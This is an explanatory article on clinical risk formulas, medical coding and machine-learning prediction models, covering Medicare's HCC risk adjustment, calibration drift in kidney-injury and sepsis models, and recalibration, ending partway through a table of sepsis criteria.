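# Replacing statistical risk models and medical coding with machine learning: calibration, oversight and accountability

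## Risk formulas, diagnosis codes and the experts who maintained them

A clinical risk formula is an equation that uses facts about a patient, such as age, laboratory results and past diagnoses, to estimate an outcome, such as the patient's chance of dying within a month or the cost of their care next year. Medical coding translates a patient's record into standard codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which insurers use to pay claims and governments use to count illness. Many risk formulas take these codes as inputs. For decades statisticians and clinicians built the formulas, and coders worked from written rules. Machine-learning systems, which derive patterns from large collections of past records, now do part of this work. Judging this change requires knowing how the older methods worked and how often they went wrong.

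Most risk formulas come from regression. A statistician collects the records of patients whose outcomes are already known, chooses a set of variables, and computes the weight for each variable that best fits those outcomes. For an event that either happens or does not, the usual method is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's risk, each x is a fact about the patient and each b is a weight. A weight of 0.69 doubles the odds of the event. Once the weights are published, anyone who has the patient's values can compute the risk and see which value contributed most. Horne and colleagues built a typical example, the Intermountain Risk Score, from age, sex and routine blood tests to predict death within 30 days. *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?*, an essay on the statistician Frank Harrell's website, presents the score as objective and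 transparent. When the outcome is a cost, the arithmetic is simpler because each weight is an amount of money and the amounts add up.

### How a coder turns a record into codes

In the United States, two federal agencies publish the coding rules: the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). The current edition, *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), took effect on October 1, 2026 and is 121 pages long. HIPAA, a federal health-information law, makes the rules binding.

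To code "appendicitis" in a discharge summary, a coder looks the term up in the Alphabetic Index, which gives a provisional code, and then checks that code in the Tabular List. Notes there may require more characters or forbid certain combinations of codes, such as those for the congenital and acquired forms of the same condition. If the doctor did not write whether the appendicitis was acute or chronic, the coder assigns the default code printed beside the main term. If the Index joins two conditions by "with", as it does diabetes and chronic kidney disease, the coder presumes that one caused the other, unless the record clearly states that they are unrelated or another guideline requires an explicit link.

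Coders rely on the provider's diagnosis rather than making their own. Under the guidelines, a provider's statement that the patient has a condition is sufficient, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. If the record contradicts itself, the coder must ask the provider to clarify. For outpatient visits, coders may not code a diagnosis that the doctor called "probable" or "suspected", although hospitals follow a different practice for inpatients. An ICD code therefore records what a clinician was willing to state in writing, which usually corresponds to the patient's disease but is not a measurement of it.

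In the United States and Britain, medical coding is a profession with its own training, while in Scandinavia junior doctors commonly do it, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*.

### From codes to dollars

Medicare's payment formula relies on the work of both medical coders and statisticians. About half of Medicare's beneficiaries belong to Medicare Advantage, in which CMS pays private insurers a monthly sum for each member. If that sum were the same for everybody, an insurer would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. CMS therefore adjusts the payment to each member's expected cost, a practice known as risk adjustment. Since 2004 it has used the Hierarchical Condition Categories (HCC) model to do this.

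CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) describes how the model sorts about 74,000 diagnosis codes into about 1,700 diagnostic groups, and those groups into 266 condition categories. Only the most severe category counts within a family of related diseases, which is why the model is called hierarchical, but unrelated diseases add up. Only 115 of the categories carry a payment weight, and only about one code in ten maps to one of them. The weights come from regressions on the records of 29 million people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service directly. The current version uses diagnoses from 2018 to predict spending in 2019.

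CMS gives the example of a hypothetical 74-year-old man who lives at home and also has full Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Over a year, his doctors and hospitals record eight diagnosis codes: one for diabetes with complications, two for heart failure, and one each for a heart attack, unstable angina, a cough, a bruised hand and a sprained wrist.

| Item | Weight | Predicted yearly cost |
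|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70–74 | 0.626 | $6,512 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.186 | $1,938 |
| Heart failure | 0.406 | $4,220 |
| Heart attack | 0.493 | $5,128 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.183 | $1,905 |
| Unstable angina | none | $0 |
| Cough, bruise and sprain | none | $0 |
| Total | 1.894 | $19,703 |

The two heart failure codes fall into one category and count once. Unstable angina adds nothing because the heart attack ranks above it in the same hierarchy, and the minor complaints belong to categories without a payment weight. Diabetes and heart failure cost more together than the sum of their separate costs, so the pair gets an extra weight. Each weight is a dollar amount divided by $10,402.85, the average predicted cost. This man's score of 1.894 means he is predicted to cost 89% more than the average beneficiary.

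CMS then multiplies the score by a base payment, which depends on the insurer's bid and the county. With a base of $1,000 a month, the raw score would produce a monthly payment of $1,894, but CMS adjusts the score before paying. For 2027, under the *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), CMS divides the score by 1.079 because average scores have gradually risen since the model's base year. It then reduces the result by 5.90% because private insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. These adjustments lower the payment to about $1,650.

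If the coder omitted the two heart failure codes, the formula would leave out both the heart failure weight and the extra weight for the pair, and the man's predicted yearly cost would fall by $6,125, nearly a third of the total.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed values. If a formula assigns a 10% risk to each of 1,000 patients, the expected number of events is 100. If 60 patients have the event, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.6, and the formula has overstated the risk by two thirds. For costs, CMS inverts the ratio, dividing predicted cost by actual cost. It calls the result the predictive ratio and treats values between 0.90 and 1.10 as accurate.

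Discrimination is how well a formula ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, which *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains as the probability that a random patient who has the event received a higher prediction than a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The formula gave all 1,000 patients above the same prediction, so it cannot rank them and its AUROC is 0.5.

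A second group of 1,000 patients shows that a formula's calibration can worsen while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose the formula gives 500 patients a 5% risk and the other 500 a 20% risk, and exactly 25 and 100 of them have the event. Calibration is perfect. Pairing each of the 125 patients who had the event with each of the 875 who did not gives 109,375 pairs. The patient with the event had the higher prediction in 47,500 pairs, and the two predictions were equal in 51,875, each of which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.67. Doubling every prediction, to 10% and 40%, raises the expected number of events to 250. Only 125 occurred, so the observed-to-expected ratio drops to 0.5. The AUROC is still 0.67 because doubling doesn't change the order of the predictions in any pair.

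Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who followed the new predictions would advise even women at extreme risk against advanced surgery. A developer who reports only the AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

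Two further numbers describe how calibration fails. Both come from fitting a new logistic regression to the observed outcomes, with the old prediction as its only input:

log odds of the event = a + b × (log odds of the predicted risk)

The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. The ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high overall; for the 1,000 patients at 10% it is about −0.55. The calibration slope is the value of b when the regression estimates both a and b. The ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too low for the lowest-risk patients and too high for the highest-risk, which often happens when a model has fitted the noise in its training data. Suppose 500 patients receive a prediction of 10% and 20% of them have the event, while 500 others receive 50% and 40% of them have it. The formula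 predicts 300 events and 300 occur, so the observed-to-expected ratio is exactly 1 and the intercept is 0. The slope is 0.45, but a hospital that checked only the totals would not detect the problem.

A formula can also be accurate for groups but rather poor for individuals. The HCC model explains between 12% and 19% of the variation in individual spending, depending on the type of beneficiary. The demographic formula that Medicare used before 2000 explained less than 1%. CMS argues that errors for individuals matter little because an insurer receives money for a large membership, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. That argument is reasonable for payment, but it would be a weak defence of a formula that decides one patient's treatment.

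### What the experts controlled

People chose the variables, following ten written principles in the HCC model. For example, diagnostic categories should make clinical sense, and extra codes for the same illness should not raise the score. Another principle excludes diagnoses that are especially open to discretion in coding. Contracted clinicians reviewed each draft of the 2024 version, which removed payment from 2,236 codes and added it to 209.

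Some of these decisions overrode the statistics. CMS does not allow a condition to have a negative weight, so it sets any that the regression produces to zero. The model also adds an amount for patients with many conditions, but the count stops at ten or more. The best statistical fit would not require this limit, which CMS set partly because it feared that further terms would compromise the model's clinical character.

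Four bodies must approve the coding rules: CMS, NCHS, the American Hospital Association and the American Health Information Management Association, which represents the coding profession. The codes change every year. According to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, the October 2026 revision added 190 codes and removed 30, for a total of 74,879.

Experts also decided when to refit the weights to newer data. CMS calls this recalibration, though elsewhere the word generally means adjusting a model's outputs to match recent outcomes without rebuilding the model. CMS publishes the weights and has to announce proposed changes and allow at least 30 days for comment, so outsiders can challenge particular weights. In January 2026, CMS's *2027 Advance Notice* proposed new weights based on diagnoses from 2023 and costs from 2024. Commenters objected that a surge of spending on skin substitutes,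 which are products for covering wounds, had distorted the weights, especially since Medicare was cutting the products' prices by 90%. CMS reran the regression with the lower prices. This reduced the increase in the weight for skin conditions from 42.9% to 9.5%, while raw scores across Medicare Advantage fell by only 0.1%.

Auditors checked the coders' work by recoding a sample of finished records and comparing the new codes with the originals. *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* describes audit as a principal element of quality control.

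### Where the old arrangement fell short

Human coders make frequent errors in such comparisons. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* (Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues, 2026) sampled 445 discharges from a Malaysian teaching hospital. Reviewers who could not see the original codes assigned the main diagnosis again and settled disagreements by a fixed procedure. The hospital's four coders had been right in 76.4% of cases. Accuracy varied significantly with the doctors' paperwork, from 81.4% where the discharge summary stated a clear main diagnosis to about 40% where it did not. The coders' education and length of service made no significant difference. The paper also cites a systematic review in which accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 97.8% across studies, with a median of 83.2%.

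Coding errors are more common in secondary diagnoses. In *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding*, Zafirah and colleagues had a senior coder redo the work of other coders at a Malaysian teaching hospital. The senior coder found errors in the main diagnosis in 49.8% of cases and in the secondary diagnoses in 81.3%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.495 for the main diagnosis and 0.108 for the secondary ones. Agreement that low also casts some doubt on the senior coder's own codes, since a single senior coder can make mistakes too. These errors are a problem for a formula like Medicare's because much of the payment depends on secondary diagnoses. If the invented man of 74 had been admitted to hospital with his heart attack, his diabetes and heart failure would most likely have been coded as secondary diagnoses.

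Coding seems to get harder as the codes get more detailed. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* reports that coders in a Chinese trial of ICD-11, the newest edition of the classification, got 91.4% of cases right when one code was enough and 79.1% when they had to combine several. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* (Chen, Hsu and Chen, 2026) cites agreement between coders of 60–80% on complex cases and error rates from 3% to 30%. There is no single figure for human accuracy, and a claim that software matches human coders means little without knowing which coders, which diagnoses and whose judgement served as the standard.

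The formulas also had problems. American hospitals and doctors moved to the tenth revision of the ICD in 2015, but the HCC model kept categories built on the ninth until 2024. Its three dementia categories, mild, moderate and severe, all have the same weight because the codes that separate them did not exist in 2018 and 2019, when the patients in its data received care. Duke-Margolis' *The Next Generation of Risk Adjustment* (2023) criticizes the model for leaving out social circumstances and the patient's ability to function, and for relying on data from traditional Medicare, where doctors record too few diagnoses. Harrell's site praises another formula, the Intermountain score, but faults its developers for not publishing a detailed calibration curve.

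CMS states that payments become less accurate the longer a model stays in use. It nevertheless withdrew the new weights it had proposed for 2027 and will keep paying from a model fitted to 2018 and 2019 data, to "allow the MA market more time to adjust". Patil and Schmidt, writing on a Georgetown University website, report that the new weights and the correction for rising average scores would together have lowered payments by 3.32%, compared with 1.12% for the correction alone. The experts who controlled the timetable were at least partly negotiating with the firms that the formula pays.

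### When a model learns its own groupings and weights

In machine learning, developers supply thousands of raw items and a training procedure groups and weights them, which committees used to do. Researchers have tested one such model, Franklin, against Medicare's formula. Earlier, at Stanford, Avati and colleagues gave a neural network 13,654 candidate features from patients' records to help doctors find patients near the end of life and consider palliative care for them. Its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the Intermountain score, but the figures come from different patients and are only loosely comparable. *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?* points out that the network was poorly calibrated, since patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk below 10%.

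Machine learning does not always have this effect. Chen and colleagues tested six neural networks that assign ICD codes, and in all of them the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than one percentage point on average. This low average error is probably less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the thousands of possible codes are obviously wrong for any given admission. The best of the six networks had an F1 score of only 0.59. F1 combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model assigns.

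A model learns to predict its label, the outcome or code recorded in its training data. In coding, the label is normally the code a human coder assigned. A model that copied the Malaysian hospital's coders perfectly would score 100% against their codes but 76.4% against the reviewers'. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026) describes imperfect labels as a structural feature of medicine and criticises developers for treating them as clean.

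Patients, care and record-keeping also change after a model is trained, so a fixed model becomes less accurate. This is called drift, and the resulting loss of calibration is called calibration drift. Regression formulas drift too. Between 2019 and 2024 the pandemic changed who was alive and what care they used, and doctors in traditional Medicare began to record more diagnoses, which CMS gives as the main reason its proposed weights differed from the old ones. Dividing every score by 1.079 corrects the average, but not the weight of a condition whose cost has risen or fallen relative to the others. With a published formula, an analyst can at least refit the weights and see which have changed. A model with thousands of interacting inputs has no comparable list of weights, so its owner has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes to notice drift at all. Cabitza and colleagues find that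 most development projects do not plan for this.

The remaining difference is the audit trail, the record that lets an outsider reconstruct why a score or code was assigned. For the man of 74, an auditor can trace the $4,220 for heart failure to a category, then to a code, and then to a clinician's note, which the auditor can request. The note exists because Medicare accepts only diagnoses from face-to-face visits that appear in the medical record. When a model has formed its own groupings, there may be no separate amount for heart failure to trace. The trail then has to consist of the exact version of the model, the data it received on the day, and some account of how those data produced the score.

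## Kidney injury prediction in US veterans' hospitals: how regression and machine learning lose calibration

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal. Patients do better the earlier treatment starts, so hospitals want to predict who is likely to develop it. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals across the United States for military veterans, and its records go back far enough to show how well a model built on old data performs years later. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used these records to follow seven models, some built by regression and some by machine learning, and found that all seven came to overpredict risk.

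### Seven models over nine years

Davis and colleagues built every model from admissions in 2003. The regression models included ordinary logistic regression. The machine-learning models included a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a neural network, which passes a patient's data through layers of weighted sums. The researchers then applied the models to admissions from the next nine years and compared the predictions with the kidney injuries that occurred.

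*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that discrimination held steady, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75 over the whole period. Calibration worsened as all the models increasingly overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew from year to year in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Those two models also remained calibrated over a wider range of predicted risks, which covered more of the admissions.

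Over the same years, the share of admissions with kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that still predicted an average risk of 7.7% at the end would have overestimated the risk by about 24%. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed this error. But if its doctors acted whenever the predicted risk passed 10%, they would have treated a growing number of patients whose real risk was below 10%.

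The newest of these data are from 2012, and the models are simple by present standards. Later work has repeatedly confirmed that calibration can fail while discrimination stays the same. The finding that machine learning drifts less has held up less well, and Davis's own thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, already included a result that qualifies it. Among the models the thesis adds for death within 30 days of admission, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. Part of machine learning's advantage may therefore have come from restraining the weights, which regression can do too.

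### Four kinds of change

A hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients shows how different changes affect the calibration intercept and slope. A negative intercept means the model overpredicts risk, and a slope below 1 means its predictions are too extreme. The hospital's model gives a 20% risk of kidney injury to the 2,000 patients whose records contain a code for chronic kidney disease, and a 4% risk to the other 8,000. At first the predictions match the outcomes exactly, so 400 patients in the first group and 320 in the second develop the injury.

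| What changes | Observed risk, predicted 4% | Observed risk, predicted 20% | Expected events | Observed events | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0% | 20.0% | 720 | 720 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Event becomes rarer for everyone | 3.2% | 16.7% | 720 | 591 | −0.22 | 1.00 |
| Hidden change in patient mix | 4.0% | 25.0% | 720 | 820 | 0.15 | 1.16 |
| Weaker link between code and injury | 5.5% | 14.0% | 720 | 720 | 0 | 0.57 |
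| Doctors use the code more freely | 4.0% | 14.7% | 880 | 720 | −0.23 | 0.79 |
| Staff record more of the injuries | 6.0% | 30.0% | 720 | 1,080 | 0.48 | 1.06 |

In the second row, better care has cut every patient's odds of kidney injury by a fifth, so only the intercept changes. This cut is close to the overall fall in the VA hospitals. Davis and colleagues found that changes in the rate of kidney injury were strongly linked to the growing overprediction.

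A change in patient mix does not by itself make the model miscalibrated. If the hospital admitted 5,000 patients of each kind, the model would predict 1,200 events and 1,200 would occur. Calibration suffers when the mix changes among patients whose risks differ but whom the model cannot distinguish. Suppose half of the 2,000 patients with the code also have heart failure, which is not among the model's inputs. Their risk is 30%, and the others' is 10%. If the share with heart failure rises to three quarters, the group's risk rises to 25%, but the model still predicts 20%. In the thesis's models of death within 30 days, the random forest, the neural network and the penalised regression were less susceptible to this kind of drift.

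The link between a predictor and the outcome can also change. Doctors might start to avoid giving kidney-damaging drugs to patients with the code, while a new drug raises everyone else's risk. In the table, the two effects cancel out, so the predicted and observed totals match and the intercept is 0, but the slope falls to 0.57. In the VA data, such changes coincided with the periods when the calibration of the different types of model diverged.

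Several changes usually happen at once. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 the predicted rate had risen to 7.6% and the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. Patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores, but surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. The AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

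The last two rows of the table show changes in record-keeping, with patients' health the same as in the first row. In one, doctors have begun to enter the code for chronic kidney disease in the records of 1,000 patients whose real risk is 4%, and the model now predicts a 20% risk for them. In the other, staff used to record half of all kidney injuries and now record three quarters, which changes the label. New coding rules can cause similar breaks in official statistics. The intercept for wider use of the chronic kidney disease code, −0.23, is almost the same as for a real fall in kidney injuries, −0.22. The slopes differ, but a hospital would need a lot of data to be sure of that.

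### Labels and alerts at two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) is a larger test of record-keeping, covering about 370,000 cases in Germany, at a community hospital and a specialised heart and diabetes centre. The researchers trained separate neural networks at each hospital to predict kidney injury, delirium and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained the networks on data from earlier years and tested them on later years, up to 2021.

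AUROC did not change significantly between years for any of the six models, and the calibration curves for kidney injury did not shift either. At the community hospital, however, the delirium and sepsis curves moved away from the observed rates at higher predicted risks, and at the heart centre the sepsis curve moved slightly. To check whether the kidney models looked stable only because kidney injury is common, the researchers repeated the analysis with fewer patients and then with a lower rate of injury, and found no shift.

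The researchers hypothesise that the labels were responsible. They identified kidney injury from laboratory values, using a fixed international definition, but took delirium and sepsis from the ICD codes assigned at discharge, which depend on coding policy and on what doctors notice. At the heart centre, recorded delirium had risen in earlier years while staff were making extensive efforts to recognise it. They did not test the hypothesis, but it fits the pattern well.

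They also concluded that the shifts had no effect on the models' clinical utility, which they measured by net benefit:

net benefit = (true alerts / patients) − (false alerts / patients) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the predicted risk at which the system raises an alert. The fraction t / (1 − t) is the harm of a false alert relative to the benefit of a true one. Net benefit did not differ significantly between years for any model at the thresholds of interest.

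That conclusion depends heavily on giving false alerts little weight. At the community hospital, the sepsis model would have raised alerts for 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, while the rate of recorded sepsis stayed at 1.7%. At least nine in ten of the 2021 alerts would have been for patients without recorded sepsis. At the 2.67% threshold used, one true alert counts as much as about 36 false ones. Five more false alerts per 100 patients without sepsis therefore count as much as one missed case among 740 patients, about 12 of whom have sepsis. A loss of that size is hard to detect statistically, but nurses would notice the extra alerts. During the pandemic, one hospital switched off a sepsis model after its alerts more than doubled.

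The German data are further limited because discharge codes don't record when an illness began, so the researchers counted an alert as correct even if it came after onset. The tests also used past records, and the study's corresponding author works for Dedalus HealthCare, a hospital software supplier.

### Does machine learning stay calibrated for longer?

A study of British heart surgery found the opposite ranking to the VA's. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them monthly until March 2019. The full data set covered 227,087 patients, of whom 2.76% died in hospital. The neural network was the best calibrated at first, but logistic regression was the best calibrated by the end and was the only model whose calibration did not decline significantly.

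The amounts were tiny, however. The neural network's average gap between predicted and observed risk widened by about 0.14 percentage points over the 27 months. Its AUROC fell more noticeably, by nearly 0.04, and the other models' AUROCs also fell. Discrimination can therefore decline over time, although it stayed stable at 0.75 in the VA. The random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, still scored best on a measure that combined calibration, discrimination and net benefit.

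Dong and colleagues also report that EuroSCORE II, the successor to the older heart-surgery formula, did far worse than all five newly fitted models, with an average calibration error of about 36 percentage points. That error is hard to reconcile with its average predictions, which were 3% for survivors and 12% for those who died. Predictions that low cannot be wrong by 36 points on average when fewer than 3% of patients die. The comparison among the five new models is safer to rely on.

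Reviews and studies from 2025 and 2026 have not settled whether regression or machine learning keeps its calibration better. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept calibration slopes of about 1 in later periods, while random forests and boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. It also cites a study in which a neural network had a slope of 0.995. In another, of deaths among dialysis patients, logistic regression reached 1.567, so the type of model evidently doesn't determine the slope.

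In 2026, *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* compared logistic regression with several kinds of boosted trees, using data from 11,764 postmenopausal women in the United States, England and China. The models identified women with chronic lung disease from nine facts such as smoking, self-rated health and arthritis. Logistic regression matched or beat the boosted trees, with an AUROC of 0.77 in the American data used to build it and 0.76 in the English data. But the simpler model transferred poorly to China, where its AUROC fell to 0.69 and the women had 2.76 times as much lung disease as it predicted.

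Some apparent ties between methods come from small samples. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, also from 2026, compares logistic regression with machine learning in 78 patients who had surgery for bleeding around the brain, and finds AUROCs from 0.870 to 0.885. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.031 or more, twice the observed range, and the paper warns against treating the result as proof that the methods are equal. Larger studies can also find near-ties. In *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, which tests models on 22,012 Americans with lung cancer, the best and worst algorithms differed by only 0.006.

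Adjusting a kidney injury model to local data seems to matter more than choosing its type, according to the systematic review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*. It cites a random forest with 20 variables that worked moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it locally. In 2019, Google's subsidiary DeepMind published a better-known model, built on VA records, to predict kidney injury 48 hours ahead. The veterans in its data were 94% male. Researchers who examined the model on the records of more than 700,000 people concluded that it works, "but not without some tweaking", according to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*. In 2025, Hu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that researchers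 should focus on the quality of the data instead of comparing methods.

### Equally accurate models, different patients

The choice of model still matters to the individual patient, because models with similar AUROCs can predict different risks for the same person. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) applied 19 methods to the records of 3.66 million people in England to predict heart disease and stroke over ten years. The models had AUROCs of about 0.87. For patients whose risk was about 10% according to QRISK3, an established British formula, a random forest predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2%, and a neural network 2.4% to 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, a level at which a doctor might offer treatment, 57.8% would have fallen below that level under another model.

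All of those ranges lie below 10%, which suggests that the machine-learning models underestimated risk as well as being inconsistent. The main reason is censoring, the loss of patients from the data before the ten years are over. Suppose 10 of 100 people will have a heart attack within ten years, but half of the 100 move to another practice almost at once. The first practice records about five heart attacks, and a model that treats the people who left as healthy estimates the risk at 5%. In the English data, only about one person in eight either stayed for ten years or developed the disease first. QRISK3 allows for censoring, but the usual machine-learning packages did not.

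In their abstract, Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as similarly calibrated, based on the Brier score. This score is the average squared error of the predictions, which is small for almost any model when the event is rare. Their calibration plot shows that the models that ignore censoring clearly underpredict risk. This bias does not explain all the disagreement, because removing the censored patients changed the level of the predictions but not how widely they varied. Even the same algorithm predicted different risks for the same patient when they ran it in different software. They conclude that developers should check the consistency of individual predictions before doctors use a model.

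### Recalibration, and when to hold back

The simplest repair is to add a constant to the log odds of every prediction. This works when the event rate has changed. For example, adding −0.22 fully corrects the second row of the table. Platt scaling also multiplies the log odds by a slope estimated from recent outcomes, which corrects predictions that are too extreme. If neither is enough, the model's owner has to refit the weights on newer data or build a new model.

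*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* describes a logistic regression recalibrated with Platt scaling. Before scaling, the calibration intercept was −2.32, meaning the model overstated the odds about tenfold, and the slope was 0.82. Afterwards, the intercept was 0.01 and the slope 1.01. The AUROC stayed at 0.799 because Platt scaling keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot help a model that has begun to rank them wrongly.

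Hospitals can recalibrate on a fixed schedule or when monitoring detects a problem. Davis and colleagues argue against relying only on annual or twice-yearly updates, since drift can speed up at any time, and recommend matching the updating plan to the type of model. Monitoring requires enough events, however, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 for testing a model. The German community hospital averaged about 14,600 cases a year, some 220 of them with sepsis, so collecting that many events would take between half a year and a year, and a monthly alarm would mostly react to chance.

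Monitoring the inputs instead is quicker but can miss a loss of calibration. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, researchers applied an unchanged model to 152 later patients. Neither the outcome nor any of the six predictors differed significantly from the original data, and the AUROC was 0.88. But the calibration slope was only 0.58, a problem that comparing the old and new inputs would not have revealed.

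Automatic recalibration can also hide a fault without fixing it. In the invented hospital where doctors began to use the code more freely, Platt scaling would lower the prediction for everyone with the code from 20% to 14.7%. The intercept would return to 0 and the slope to 1. But the 2,000 patients whose risk is 20% would get the same prediction as 1,000 patients whose risk is 4%. If the hospital raises alerts at 15%, none of the 2,000 would trigger one any longer, yet the calibration report would look perfect. The right repair is to restore the code's meaning or give the model a better input, such as a laboratory value.

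The same thing can happen when the change in outcomes is real. If a new drug is damaging kidneys, observed injuries will exceed predictions, which may be the first sign of the harm. Raising every prediction to match would make the excess disappear. If doctors instead order fewer blood tests, they will detect fewer injuries, and recalibration will lower the predicted risk of patients who are as ill as before.

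Recalibrating before the cause is known can still be justified, because doctors will otherwise keep acting on wrong predictions in the meantime. A temporary correction is reasonable if the hospital keeps the old predictions, records the reason for the change in the audit trail and keeps looking for the cause. Automatic quarterly recalibration meets none of these conditions unless someone is responsible for reading the results.

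### When a prediction changes the treatment

All these checks compare predictions with outcomes, but a model in use can change those outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult topic. If doctors respond to a high prediction with effective treatment, they will prevent some of the predicted events, and the model will appear to overpredict. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patients without the treatment.

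The opposite case, in which acting on a wrong prediction makes it come true, is worse. A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients with severe kidney injury, 500 in group A and 500 in the frailer group B. With dialysis, 20% of group A and 40% of group B die. The hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere that predicts 20% for group A and 60% for group B, and its doctors stop offering dialysis to anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 50%. Without dialysis, 60% of group B die, as the model predicted.

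Now suppose the hospital had instead adopted a model with the correct predictions, 20% and 40%, and its doctors had more closely monitored everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. This would reduce deaths in group B to 25%.

| | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Observed-to-expected ratio | Slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful model, before use | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Harmful model, in use | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
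| Helpful model, before use | 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Helpful model, in use | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

Using the harmful model leads to 100 more deaths, but its calibration becomes perfect and its AUROC rises. Every measure gets worse for the helpful model, even though using it saves 75 lives. An automatic recalibration would then lower the helpful model's prediction for group B from 40% to 25%. Because that is below the 30% threshold, the closer monitoring would stop and deaths in group B would go back up to 40%.

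If a model is calibrated at every level of predicted risk both before and after deployment, and nothing else has changed, then it has not changed patients' average outcome at any level. This is because calibration means that the death rate at each level equals the predicted risk, which is the same both times. A model that is well calibrated in use can therefore have had no effect on outcomes, or, if it was miscalibrated before deployment, can have caused harm or benefit.

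In a shadow test, doctors do not see the predictions and cannot act on them, which avoids part of the problem. The test measures calibration under existing care, but not whether using the model would help anyone. To learn that, a hospital has to compare patients whose doctors see the predictions with similar patients whose doctors do not, preferably by assigning them at random. Such evidence is scarce for kidney injury. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* cites one review that found calibration was seldom reported, and another, covering only models tested on outside data, that found limited evidence of clinical benefit.

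## The Epic sepsis model: a proprietary score in place of published criteria

No single test establishes sepsis, and its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also appear in many patients who are in no danger. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), sepsis accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and survival depends on early treatment. Hospitals long screened for it with published criteria that a nurse could check by hand. Starting in 2018, hundreds of them adopted a proprietary score from Epic Systems, the company that supplies their electronic records.

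### Criteria a nurse could check by hand

In 1992 a group of American specialists published criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), the body's general reaction to infection or injury. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), published in 1996, grades the failure of six organ systems. In 2016 an international group built the current definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, around SOFA and added a quick bedside version, qSOFA. Early warning scores such as Britain's NEWS2 are used more broadly to identify patients who are deteriorating for any reason.

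| Criteria | What staff check | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| SIRS | Temperature above 38°C or below 36°C; pulse above 90; more than 20 breaths a minute; abnormal white cell count | Two or more |
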